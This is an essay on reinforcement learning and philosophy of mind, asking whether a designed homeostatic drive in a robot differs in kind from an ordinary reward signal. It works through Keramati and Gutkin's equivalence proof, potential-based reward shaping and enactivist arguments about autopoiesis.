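# Whether a designed homeostatic variable differs in kind from an ordinary reward signal

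## Reward signals, drives and the question between them

A homeostatic variable is an internal quantity, such as body temperature or battery charge, that a system acts to keep near a set level. Animals have many, and engineers have been giving them to robots since the 1990s. Some engineers and neuroscientists now hope that a machine with such a variable to regulate would come to care about what happens to it. Most machines that learn by trial and error instead receive a number, the reward signal, after each action, and training shapes them to accumulate as much of it as they can. The dispute is over whether a designed homeostatic variable differs in kind from a reward signal or is simply a reward signal described in biological terms.

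### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lays out its standard formal setting, the Markov decision process, for robots. At each time step, the agent (the program that makes the decisions) observes the state of its environment and selects an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the agent receives a reward, which is always a single number. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy to get more reward over time.

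"More reward over time" needs a definition, because a policy that pays now may cost a great deal later. The quantity to maximize is the expected value of the return, a weighted sum of all the rewards to come:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and each reward is multiplied by it once for every time step that the reward comes after the next one. If γ is 0.9, a point on the next step counts in full, a point one step later counts as 0.9, and a point ten steps later counts as about 0.35. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that when γ is 0, only the next reward counts, so a robot that must cross a room to reach a rewarded object has no reason to set out. When γ is 1 and the task never ends, the sum of rewards can be infinite, in which case it can't be used to rank policies.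 For values in between, a constant reward R on every step adds up to R/(1 − γ), so one point per step forever is worth ten points when γ is 0.9.

Many learning methods estimate the return for each action in each state and correct the estimate after every step. Q-learning, a well-known example, moves the old estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate for the next state. Suppose a robot earns one point for docking at a charger, each practice run ends at the dock, all estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each correction goes half the way. After one successful run, the estimate for the final move is 0.5. On the next run, the estimate for the move before it, which earns no reward, rises to half of 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.23. With more runs, the estimates for earlier moves along the route also rise, until the robot heads for the charger from the far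 side of the room.

The standard theory of reinforcement learning leaves the designer to decide in advance what earns a reward, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) observe in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*. The designer can choose badly. For example, a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Many researchers nevertheless accept the reward hypothesis, the claim that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal, the reward.

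In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) separate the question of whether an agent evaluates its own behaviour from the question of where the criteria of success come from. A system that learns from examples labelled by people doesn't evaluate its behaviour, since it has only their labels to go by. A controller with a target, such as a thermostat, continuously measures how far it is from that target. A reinforcement learner assesses whole stretches of behaviour, including delayed effects. But Rafiee and Sutton note that somebody else has specified the criterion for both the controller and the reinforcement learner. This admission carries some weight because Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning.

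Placing the critic, the component that issues rewards, inside an agent does not by itself make the criterion the agent's own, because the designer may still have written all of the critic's code. In *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) note that traditional models place the critic outside the agent, whereas an animal's reward signal consists of nerve activity, so its critic is within the organism. But "inside" has a loose meaning in this field. By the usual convention, whatever the agent cannot change at will belongs to its environment. That includes a robot's motors and sensors, and also the computation of reward, even when a chip in the robot's chest performs it.

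### Homeostasis, drive and the homeostat

The French physiologist Claude Bernard argued in 1878 that birds and mammals can live freely in changing surroundings because they keep the fluids around their tissues stable. In 1926 the American physiologist Walter Cannon named such stability homeostasis. Bechtel and Bich (2024) note in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* that Cannon chose the Greek root for "similar" over the one for "same" because he had ranges in mind. By his figures, normal human temperature varies between 36.3 and 37.3°C over a day. At 42 or 43°C, certain proteins in nerve cells coagulate. The body often lets a quantity drift within its range and starts its more elaborate defences only near the limits.

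The single fixed target came from the cyberneticists, the mid-century theorists of control in animals and machines. Their model was the thermostat, which compares a measured value with a setpoint and acts to shrink the difference. This is called negative feedback, and in 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed that all purposeful behaviour requires it. The philosopher Hans Jonas objected ten years later that a feedback mechanism gets its goal from the larger system in which it operates, which in biology is the organism. Animals also may not have setpoints in the engineer's sense. A thermostat has an adjustable part that holds the target temperature, and a region of the brain was long thought to do the same for body temperature. The physiologist Andrej Romanovsky argues that this region does not compare the current temperature with a stored one, and that body temperature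 stays steady because many separate processes balance out. If he is right, a mammal's "setpoint" is partly a physiologist's summary of where those processes settle, unlike a robot's, which somebody wrote into its code.

Homeostasis explains why a thirsty animal needs water, but not how it learns where to find some. In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull linked need to learning with his drive-reduction theory. For Hull, a need arises when the body departs from its optimum, and a drive turns that need into motivation. An outcome that reduces the drive strengthens the behaviour that led to it. A rat learns to press a lever for food because the food relieves its hunger.

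Five years later the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby finished the homeostat, a machine that could bring itself into balance without using reward. It consisted of four Royal Air Force bomb-control units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, wired so that every unit's output disturbed the other three. Ashby used the term "essential variables" for the quantities an organism must keep within limits to survive, and in the homeostat the angles of the magnets represented them. When a magnet swung too far from the centre, a switch in its unit stepped at random to a new setting, which changed how that unit responded to the others. The switching stopped when the machine reached a combination of settings that held all four magnets near the middle. If it never reached one, nothing happened to the homeostat, because a magnet at the end of its swing did no damage. The angles were "essential" because Ashby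 had designated them so.

The theory of reward developed partly in opposition to the homeostatic tradition. A. Harry Klopf, a US Air Force scientist whose ideas launched modern research on reinforcement learning in the late 1970s, held that systems that maximize something differ in kind from systems that seek equilibrium, and that maximizing systems are the key to intelligence.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014) later combined drives and reward signals in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They treat the body's internal state as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated quantity, such as glucose or temperature. Drive is a single number measuring how far that point is from the setpoint, and an outcome's reward is the amount by which it reduces drive. Any ordinary learning algorithm can use this reward.

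Roboticists had already been working along similar lines. Moerland and colleagues survey several such systems, including one from 1998 whose "hunger" rose with every step spent without resources, "pain" with collisions and "temperature" with heavy use of the motors. They explain why a machine might need hunger by comparing a robot's energy level to human blood sugar and its mechanical integrity to the integrity of a body. The comparison is fair when the robot has a real energy level, but much weaker when "blood sugar" is a variable in a program that goes up when the agent finds "food", as in some of the systems they list.

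### Four robots

An example with four robots keeps these cases apart.

Robot A earns one point whenever it docks at a charger. It gets its power from an overhead cable, so docking gives it nothing except the point. The hundredth docking of the day earns as much as the first.

Robot B has the same kind of cable as robot A, but its memory holds a number called "energy" with a setpoint of 100. The program lowers the number by one on every step away from the dock and raises it while the robot is docked. The robot's reward is the fall in drive, which is the number's distance from the setpoint. If a stay at the dock takes the number from 40 to 70, the distance shrinks from 60 to 30 and the robot earns 30 points. If the robot stays too long and the number climbs from 100 to 110, it loses 10. Unlike A, B therefore leaves the dock when the number reaches the setpoint and comes back when it is low.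 But the number affects nothing else, so the wheels turn as fast at zero as at 100.

Robot C can run an exact copy of B's program. It has no cable, and its number is the measured charge of the battery that powers it. As the charge falls, the motors weaken, and eventually the processor stops, along with the program tracking the charge.

Robot D, which is imaginary, makes and repairs its own parts, including the parts that do the making and repairing, and it falls apart if it stops. Robot C can sit for months with a flat battery and work again once somebody charges it, but D would have fallen apart by then. Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether self-maintenance in an artificial agent should mean maintaining its battery state, its hardware integrity or its learned competence. Robot C is designed around its battery, while D maintains its hardware, including the machinery that does the maintenance.

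### Three senses of "in kind"

Whether these robots differ in kind depends on what "differ in kind" means, and writers on the subject use the phrase in different ways.

The question can be treated as mathematical. Two signals are then the same in kind if a designer can express the same things with either and the same policy is best under both. Robot B's reward depends on how depleted B is, and A's does not. This difference seems shallow by that standard, because a reward may depend on any feature of the state. Moerland and colleagues remark that a homeostatic learner needs its internal variables in its state anyway, or it could not learn to act differently when hungry and when full.

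The phrase can also concern the variable's physical role, meaning what else in the machine depends on it. In this sense, C differs in kind from B. Their reward functions may be identical, but their actions have different consequences, because a low number makes C's motors fail and doesn't affect B's. A technician who types 100 into B's memory removes B's entire deficit, but setting C's battery gauge to 100 leaves the battery as empty as before, and C will soon stop.

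Finally, the question may be whether the agent has stakes, meaning something of its own to gain or lose, rather than just a score that an observer keeps. Physical dependence does not obviously settle this, since a car stops without petrol, yet few people suppose that the petrol matters to the car. Stakes do not obviously require physical dependence either, since people care about many things whose loss they would survive, such as a football club. Most of the argument over machines with needs is about stakes, but the evidence on each side tends to concern the mathematics or the physics, and it always takes a further step to get from that evidence to what matters to the machine.

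The deflationary answer is that a need is a reward under another description. It rests on a proof by Keramati and Gutkin that, as long as later rewards and deviations are discounted, the policy that collects the most homeostatic reward also stays closest to the setpoint. Enactivists, who understand the mind through the activity by which living things keep themselves going, reply that things matter only to a system that continually produces itself, a form of organization they call autopoiesis. Of the four robots, only D comes near it. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) ask whose goals an intelligent machine pursues, and propose machines that regulate their own bodies to preserve themselves, in the hope that such machines might care about what they do. Other philosophers locate genuine value outside self-maintenance, in the history that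 gave a state its function, in desire, or in the capacity to feel.

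## The case for no difference: keeping a setpoint is maximizing a reward

The case for no difference rests on a short algebraic argument that collecting the most homeostatic reward is equivalent to staying closest to the setpoint. If the argument is correct, robot B maximizes reward in the same sense as robot A, and the two differ only in the reward functions their designers gave them. Keramati and Gutkin announced the result in 2011 in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, and their 2014 paper gives the full proof.

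### The proof

Keramati and Gutkin define drive by the formula

$$D = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}$$

For each regulated quantity, $h_i$ is the current level and $h_i^*$ the setpoint. The drive is the m-th root of the sum of the deviations, each raised to the power n. In the 2014 version, n > m > 1. (The 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues swaps the two letters.) Because n exceeds m, drive climbs more steeply as a single deviation grows, so the tenth missing unit of glucose adds more drive than the first. With n = 4 and m = 2, for example, the drive for a single quantity is the square of its deviation. Because m exceeds 1, a large deficit in one quantity reduces the effect of a change in another. Robot B's drive, the distance from 100, is the case in which n and m both equal 1.

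The reward for a step is the drive before it minus the drive after it. Suppose the drive starts at D₀, passes through D₁, D₂ and so on, and ends at zero when the agent reaches the setpoint. The discounted sum of rewards along the path is

$$(D_0 - D_1) + \gamma (D_1 - D_2) + \gamma^2 (D_2 - D_3) + \dots$$

Every value after D₀ appears twice. D₁ counts against the agent on the step that leads to it and in the agent's favour on the step that leads away from it, but the later step carries one more factor of γ. What remains of D₁ is −D₁ + γD₁, or −(1 − γ)D₁. What remains of D₂ is −(1 − γ)D₂ times γ, and so on down the path. Collecting the terms gives

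$$\text{discounted reward} = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\,(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \dots)$$

The sum in the last bracket is the discounted deviation, the total distance from the setpoint with later distances counting for less. The agent can't change D₀, which is where it starts, and 1 − γ is positive as long as γ is below 1, so lowering the discounted deviation raises the discounted reward.

Here are three paths from a drive of 10 down to zero, with γ at 0.9:

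| Path of the drive | Rewards | Discounted deviation | Discounted reward | Reward without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: 10, 5, 0 | 5, 5 | 5 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Detour: 10, 12, 0 | −2, 12 | 12 | 8.8 | 10 |
| Slow: 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 18.1 | 8.2 | 10 |

The direct path earns 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5, and the formula gives the same figure, 10 − 0.1 × 5. The detour earns −2 + 0.9 × 12 = 8.8, which is 10 − 0.1 × 12. An agent that can take either route takes the direct one. If it can choose only between the detour and the slow path, it takes the detour, even though the detour increases the deviation at first. Yoshida and colleagues give fever as a natural example. An infection raises an animal's temperature, which adds to its deviation for a while, but the heat helps the body clear the infection and so lowers the total deviation over time.

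### What discounting contributes

Without discounting, all three paths earn 10. The agent regains on the way down the 2 it lost on the way up, so the total depends only on the endpoints, and the agent is indifferent between the direct path and the detour. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a hill walk, with height standing for drive. A walker who earns a point for every metre of descent and loses one for every metre of climb ends up with the same total by any route between two places, even a route over the summit, which might be fatal for a real animal.

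Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals discount the future because seeking reward would not otherwise keep them stable. But the need for discounting comes from defining reward as the reduction in drive. An agent that instead received a penalty equal to its drive at every step would accumulate a penalty of 5 on the direct path and 12 on the detour, so it would avoid the detour without any discounting. Defining reward as drive reduction also gives a far-sighted agent very little reason to prefer one route over the other. With γ at 0.99, the total reward is 9.95 for the direct path and 9.88 for the detour.

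They add that their results hold for any form of discounting, including the hyperbolic kind, in which the weights on successive rewards are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Any discounting breaks the tie between the direct path and the detour, but the exact equivalence requires each weight to be the same fraction of the one before. Under hyperbolic weights, the path 10, 6, 0, 0 gives a total reward of 7 and a weighted deviation of 6, while the path 10, 3, 7, 0 gives a reward of about 7.3 and a deviation of 6.5. The reward-maximizing agent therefore chooses the path with the larger deviation.

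### Paths that stop short and paths that never end

The 2014 proof compares only paths that end at the setpoint. If a path of w steps ends anywhere else, the sum keeps an extra term, −γʷ times the final drive, and the two measures can disagree. Take two-step paths with γ at 0.9. A path with drive values 10, 4, 4 has a discounted deviation of 7.6 and earns a reward of 6. The path 10, 9, 0 has a larger discounted deviation, 9, but earns 9.1. Minimizing deviation therefore favors the first path, while maximizing reward favors the second. The conflict comes from ending the count after two steps, since an agent that stayed at 4 forever would accumulate far more deviation than one that stayed at 0.

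Living things rarely stay at their setpoints. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) object in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* that the original framework treats homeostasis as an episode with an end, although an animal's internal state keeps drifting even while the animal does nothing. Robot B's number drifts too, dropping by one on every step away from the dock.

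The equivalence still holds despite this objection if the drive has an upper limit. On an endless path, the leftover term then shrinks towards zero, because γʷ does and the drive stays below its limit. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) proved the corresponding result for continuous time in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*. There the value of a policy is the present drive plus ln(γ) times the discounted deviation. Since γ is below 1, ln(γ) is negative (about −0.105 for γ = 0.9) and takes the place of −(1 − γ). They justify the upper limit by arguing that when a variable in the agent's body goes too far, either the body corrects it or the agent dies. The identity also holds when outcomes are random, because it holds on every possible path and therefore on average.

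### A penalty and a shaping term

A more general result from computer science explains why the algebra works. Reward shaping adds extra rewards to guide a learner towards a goal it would seldom reach by accident. Careless shaping can teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an agent that learned to go round in circles because it earned reward for moving towards its goal and lost nothing by moving away.

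Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that never changes which policies are best. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and for a move from s to a next state s′ adds

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A learner that goes round in a circle gains nothing from this extra reward, because it loses on the way out whatever it gained on the way in. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that a designer who knows nothing about the task can't be sure any other form of extra reward will leave the best policies unchanged.

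Now let the potential be minus the drive. A state far from the setpoint then has a low potential, and F equals the old drive minus γ times the new drive. The drive-reduction reward splits neatly in two:

$$D - D' = (D - \gamma D') - (1-\gamma)D'$$

The first part is a shaping term, so it doesn't affect which policies are best. The second part is a penalty proportional to how far the agent is from the setpoint after the step. On the detour, the step from 10 to 12 has a shaping term of −0.8 and a penalty of −1.2, for a total reward of −2. The step from 12 to 0 has a shaping term of 12 and no penalty. The discounted shaping terms add up to 10 on both the detour and the direct path, so only the penalties make their totals differ. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged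 only if the potential is zero wherever an episode ends. Keramati and Gutkin's proof meets this condition by assuming that every path ends at the setpoint.

A homeostatic learner has the same best policies as an ordinary learner that is penalized for being away from a target. Roboticists have used such penalties for decades to make arms reach and carts balance poles, and nobody thinks these machines need to reach their targets.

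For almost all Q-learners, the homeostatic form of the reward has the same effect as a change in starting estimates. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learner with shaping makes exactly the same corrections to its estimates as one without shaping whose initial estimates are higher by the potential. If both also choose actions by comparing estimates, as almost all Q-learners do, they are equally likely to take any given action after the same experiences. An engineer could therefore replace robot B's drive-reduction reward with the plain penalty, lower the starting estimates by the drive in each state, and get a robot that learns and behaves identically.

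### Turning a reward into a setpoint

Maximizing a reward can also be translated into keeping a setpoint. Any reward with a highest possible value, R_max, can be treated as an internal variable whose setpoint is R_max. Its deviation at each step is R_max − R. Over an endless task, the total discounted deviation is R_max/(1 − γ) minus the discounted return. The first term is constant, so the policy with the smallest total deviation is the one with the largest return.

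This method makes Robot A a homeostatic machine without changing anything in the robot. Its "docking level" has a setpoint of 1, stays at 0 for most of the day, and reaches 1 when the robot docks. With γ at 0.9, the discounted deviation from the setpoint is 10 minus the return. In tasks that end, subtracting a constant on every step makes long episodes look worse than short ones. The remedy is to keep counting steps after the end, with a reward of zero on each. The method fails for a reward with no upper limit, such as profit, because there is no maximum to serve as the setpoint.

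Laurencon and colleagues cite a more substantial proposal along these lines by the psychologists Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield, who argue that people pursue long-term ambitions by setting themselves intermediate goals. On this view, someone getting rich is working through a series of financial setpoints. Klopf's contrast between systems that maximize and systems that seek equilibrium is hard to maintain, at least mathematically, when each can be rewritten as the other.

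A related piece of algebra concerns pleasures that seem to have nothing to do with need. In the initial discussion of the 2014 paper at eLife, the journal that published it, one participant pointed out that people and many animals do things that are clearly not homeostatic, such as overeating and taking drugs. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a bonus T to the drive-reduction reward, whatever the state of the eater. T is a robot-A sort of reward, a fixed amount for an event. Suppose the drive is the squared deviation and the eater consumes an amount K when its level is H. The reward is

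$$(H - H^*)^2 - (H + K - H^*)^2 + T = -2K(H - H^*) - K^2 + T$$

Raising the setpoint H* by s, with no bonus, would add 2Ks to the reward for a portion of size K. A bonus of T therefore has the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/(2K). Suppose the setpoint and the level are both 100 and the portion is 5. Ordinary food raises the level to 105 and gives a reward of −25. With a bonus of 50, the same portion gives a reward of 25. With no bonus and a setpoint of 105, the drive falls from 25 to 0, so the reward is again 25. Keramati and Gutkin give another reading that fits equally well, in which the eater has the normal setpoint but underestimates its level by 5 units.

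This equivalence is narrower than the main one. It holds for only one portion size at a time, since the same bonus on a portion of 10 corresponds to a shift of only 2.5. It also covers only meals, not the time between them. When the level drops from 100 to 95, an animal with a setpoint of 100 loses 25 points and an animal with a setpoint of 105 loses 75. Still, someone who saw only the rewards from meals of one size could not tell whether the animal needed more food than usual or just liked it more.

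### What a drive function adds

A drive-based reward still differs from the fixed reward of one point that robot A earns at the dock. The differences are clearest when the drive is the squared deviation. An agent with a deficit of x that takes in k units then earns x² − (x − k)², or 2xk − k².

With a deficit of 10 and portions of 5, the first portion reduces the drive from 100 to 25 and earns 75 points. The second reduces it from 25 to 0 and earns 25. The third overshoots the setpoint and loses 25. Robot A would have earned the same amount for each portion. Earlier models of hunger multiplied the size of the meal by the need for it, which amounts to keeping the term 2xk and leaving out k², so a larger meal was always better for a hungry animal. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, value rises with meal size to a peak and then falls. At a deficit of 10, a meal of 10 units earns 100 points, a meal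 of 15 earns 75, and a meal of 20 earns nothing. Keramati and Gutkin propose this curve as a test that could distinguish the two kinds of model.

Deprivation makes the same portion more valuable. Five units earn 75 points at a deficit of 10 and 175 at a deficit of 20. This fits experiments in which hungry rats keep working for food after the required effort has risen past the point where better-fed rats give up.

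The agent also avoids risk. At a deficit of 10, a guaranteed 5 units brings a reward of 75. A coin toss between 10 units and nothing also yields 5 units on average, but its average reward is only 50, because losing leaves the agent with its whole deficit. In a simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, an agent chose between two compartments that supplied the same energy on average, and it learned to prefer the one with the steadier supply.

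Modeling competition between needs requires a drive that depends on two quantities, and the choice of m then matters. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square root of x⁴ + y⁴, where x is hunger and y is thirst. An animal that is hungry by 10 and not thirsty earns 75 points for 5 units of food, as before. If it is also thirsty by 10, the same food lowers its drive from about 141 to about 103 and earns only 38 points, so thirst makes food less rewarding. The 2014 paper's formula for this effect has the wrong sign. It gives the change in reward as positive, although the text beside it describes an inhibition. The 2011 paper and the 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues correctly give it as negative.

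Most of these effects depend on the shape of the curve. If the drive is simply the distance from the setpoint, as in robot B, 5 units earn 5 points at a deficit of 10 or of 20, the coin toss is as good as the certain meal, and thirst doesn't change the value of food. Only satiation and the penalty for overshooting remain, because they come from having a setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledged in 2011 that the behaviour depends on the function they chose. A designer could also write 2xk − k² into a reward function without using the word "drive". Economists have long described buyers with similar tastes, for whom each further cake is worth less than the last and cake is worth more with coffee.

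One pattern depends more on learning than on the curve. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. In a 1980 experiment, rats received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive cue, and the drop in temperature shrank each day until it was gone by the eighth. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. The rats had learned to warm themselves in advance. A thermostat can't do this, because when the cue comes it has no error to correct. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced the pattern with a simulated agent that could warm itself on seeing the cue. It learned to do this because warming led to smaller deviations later, and so to smaller punishments. The foresight here comes from the reinforcement learning, as one would expect if the deflationary argument is right.

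### How much a shared optimum proves

Even so, two very different systems can have the same best policies. Doubling every reward leaves the best policies unchanged, and a reward of zero for everything makes every policy best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) goes beyond the result of Ng and colleagues and works out the full set of changes to a reward that leave the best policies unchanged. But this equivalence only describes what a perfect agent would do. Real learners are imperfect, and the form of the reward affects what they learn and how fast.

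Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, compared several ways of defining a homeostatic reward for a simulated body with continuous motor control. The reward based on the difference in drive performed best. This doesn't conflict with Wiewiora's proof, because the proof concerns learners that hold a separate estimate for each state and action, and Yoshida and colleagues used a neural network. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the classical guarantee covers only potentials that stay fixed over time. If an agent's setpoint shifts with experience, as Keramati and Gutkin suggest a drug user's might, the guarantee applies only if the setpoint counts as part of the agent's state.

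A simulation in the 2014 paper shows how much an agent's learned behavior can differ from what optimality requires. An agent with no prior knowledge began 30 units from its setpoint and could move one unit up or down at a time. In a million steps it never strayed more than 40 units away, because every step outward brought a punishment that made the agent less likely to repeat it. Keramati and Gutkin found a similar boundary for every discount factor they tried, including 1. Yet their proof shows that with a discount factor of 1, the agent has no reason to prefer a short path to a long one.

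Agents with the same optimum can also respond differently when their needs change. Keramati and Gutkin describe one kind of learner that stores only a value for each action, and another that stores what each action leads to. After training, both may press the same lever for food. If the experimenter then makes them thirsty, the second can work out that food is now worth less, while the first has to press the lever to find out. Animals appear to learn in both ways. They may even respond appropriately to an outcome they have never experienced in their current state of need.

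A more basic difficulty is that it is easy to redescribe a system as maximizing a reward. As Keramati and Gutkin observe, a system can settle at a steady level without storing a setpoint anywhere, and a theorist can still write down an energy function with its lowest point at that level and call it the drive. This works for an animal whose temperature results from many processes in balance, as Romanovsky describes. It also works for a marble that comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl, if the theorist assigns it a reward equal to its loss of height. But the marble has no reward signal, since it receives no number and learns nothing. Robot B receives a number and learns from it, so the deflationary conclusion fits it well. That fit depends on how B works inside, which the equivalence alone could not have established.

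The equation can also be read in either direction. The deflationist takes it to mean that keeping a setpoint is nothing more than maximizing a reward. Keramati and Gutkin drew the opposite lesson in 2011 and called reward maximization a means to "the more basic objective of maintaining homeostasis". Their reason was that psychologists tend to define reward as whatever animals seek and then use reward to explain what animals seek, whereas a physiologist can measure whether a temperature is stable. They also related drive to a third quantity, the improbability of finding the animal in its present state. Theories in which animals minimize this improbability do not need the concept of reward. The same behaviour can be described in terms of reward, drive or improbability, and the algebra gives no reason to prefer one description over the others.

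The proof also doesn't bear on the contrast between robots B and C. It uses only a sequence of drive values, so it holds equally for a number in memory and for the charge of a battery. The robots may still have different best policies, because a low value slows and eventually stops only robot C. In the standard formalism, such facts belong to the transition function, which describes which states follow from which actions, and not to the reward function.

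### Needs that one number cannot rank

The deflationary argument also assumes that a single number can represent everything an agent needs. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) represents a goal as preferences over possible histories of what an agent observes and does, including gambles between histories. It shows that a single-number reward that depends only on the agent's latest experience can capture those preferences if and only if they satisfy five conditions.

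Four of the conditions come from the classical theory of rational choice. The preferences must rank every pair of options and must not form a cycle. Independence requires that an agent that prefers one option to another keep that preference when a coin toss might replace either of them with the same third option. Continuity requires that when one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. The fifth condition is new and concerns time. Adding the same experience to the start of two histories may weaken the preference between them by some factor from 0 to 1, but may not reverse it.

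Bodily needs might violate the continuity condition. Suppose an animal prefers breathing with a meal to breathing without one, prefers either to suffocating, and will not accept any risk of suffocation to get a meal. Then no gamble between breathing with a meal and suffocating is exactly as good as breathing without a meal, so no single reward can represent the animal's preferences. Real animals probably don't have such preferences, since many risk their lives for food every day.

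Goals with hard limits can violate independence. Suppose a robot should deliver as many parcels as it can while keeping its average motor temperature at or below 60°C. Route 1 delivers one parcel at 60°C, route 2 delivers three at 70°C, and resting delivers none at 50°C. The robot should prefer route 1 to route 2, because route 2 breaks the limit. But if a coin flip decides between the chosen route and resting, route 2 averages one and a half parcels at 60°C, and route 1 averages half a parcel at 55°C. Both now meet the limit, so the robot should prefer route 2. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that goals with constraints don't always fit their account of what a goal is. Someone who thinks keeping a motor cool on average is a perfectly good goal may prefer to reject the account.

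These results show limits on what a reward can express, but they do little to set homeostatic reinforcement learning apart, because a drive is also a single number. In the square-root formula above, being hungry by 10 and being thirsty by 10 each give a drive of 100, so the agent is indifferent between them, and a large enough gain in one need will always make up for a small loss in the other. The same would be true of Robot B if it had ten internal variables. A machine built like Ashby's homeostat is a better candidate for something a reward leaves out, since any one of its variables can trigger a change by crossing its own limit, and there is no overall score in which a gain in one variable can make up for a loss in another.

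A reward that captures every preference exactly may still leave out other things about the agent. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no suitable reward, and leaves open whether reward can produce "the right kinds of attributes of cognition, not just behavior". The theorem of Bowling and colleagues applies whether the preferences belong to the agent, which can compute the reward from its own observations, or to a designer, who observes the world separately and sends the agent a signal. The five conditions are the same in both cases, so a reward function that satisfies them may express the agent's preferences or only its designer's.

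## The enactivist case: only what an agent's existence depends on matters to it

Enactivists believe that a designed homeostatic variable expresses only its designer's preferences. They can accept all of Keramati and Gutkin's algebra, because their objection applies equally to a fixed reward and a drive. In their view, things matter only to a system that must keep producing itself in order to exist, and a robot goes on existing whether or not it reaches its setpoint.

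### From metabolism to purpose

Jonas set out his alternative to the cyberneticists' account of purpose in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He doubts that a target-seeking torpedo can have a purpose, even though feedback connects its detection of a ship to its steering and an observer can easily describe it as trying to hit the ship. In an animal, he argues, sensing leads to movement through the animal's own concern. A torpedo has nothing to be concerned about, because it exists as fully on its rack as in the water. An organism has to keep going, and may fail to, because "to be going is its very existence".

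An organism stays alive through metabolism, the chemical activity by which it takes in matter and energy and rebuilds itself. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom". An organism is free of any particular matter, since molecules pass through it while its form persists, but it needs a constant supply of new matter. Once the exchange stops, the organism is only the matter it happens to contain, and it is dead. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, contrast this with robots. A robot consists of the parts its builder assembled, and it remains the same robot when it runs out of energy. Engineers want this, since a machine that fell apart whenever its battery ran down would be useless, but it means the robot lacks needful freedom.

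Jonas then moved from metabolism to concern. He wrote that "we impute concern" to an entity that exists by constantly regenerating itself, and that its minimum concern is to carry on being. Imputing concern to a bacterium doesn't show that it has any. Froese and Ziemke concede that the step isn't logically necessary and doesn't explain why there is something it is like to be a living thing. They ask readers to judge it by how coherent a theory it makes possible. That is a reasonable request, but it leaves the step well short of proven.

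In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave a more exact description of what metabolism achieves. They called a system autopoietic if it is a network of processes whose components continually regenerate the network that produces them and mark the system off from its surroundings as a distinct unit. In a single cell, the standard example, chemical reactions make the membrane, and the membrane keeps the reactions going by stopping the chemicals from drifting apart. A car factory is not autopoietic because it produces cars, while other factories produce its machines.

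This definition doesn't include purpose, and Maturana and Varela at first denied that living systems have any. Later enactivists made explicit that the system must be precarious, meaning that its processes would run down without each other's support. Varela later generalized the idea to non-chemical systems, such as the nervous system. Froese and Ziemke call the general property constitutive autonomy. At least in principle, a self-producing machine without cells could have it.

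Varela changed his mind about purpose. In "Life after Kant" (2002), Andreas Weber and Varela combined autopoiesis with Jonas's philosophy and with Immanuel Kant's notion of a natural purpose, a thing that is both cause and effect of itself. Kant's example was a tree, which produces other trees, produces itself as it grows, and has parts that keep one another alive. The parts of a natural purpose must exist for the sake of one another and also produce one another. A watch meets only the first condition, since every wheel is there to help move the hands, but no wheel makes another wheel. Kant thought that observers need the idea of purpose in nature to understand organisms, and that science could not explain it. Weber and Varela held that self-production makes purpose a real feature of the organism.

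With two later additions, by Ezequiel Di Paolo in 2005 and by the philosopher Evan Thompson in *Mind in Life* (2007), the argument runs as follows:

1. A living system must act to go on existing.
2. Its activity produces the parts and the boundary of which it consists, so what the activity maintains is the system itself.
3. The activity can fail at any time, because each process would run down without the others.
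4. The system therefore has an end of its own, which is to continue.
5. Events that support this end are good for the system, and events that threaten it are bad for it.
6. A system that registers whether it is nearing the limits of its viability, and acts on the difference, treats events as better or worse.
7. Such a system has a point of view from which its surroundings mean something.

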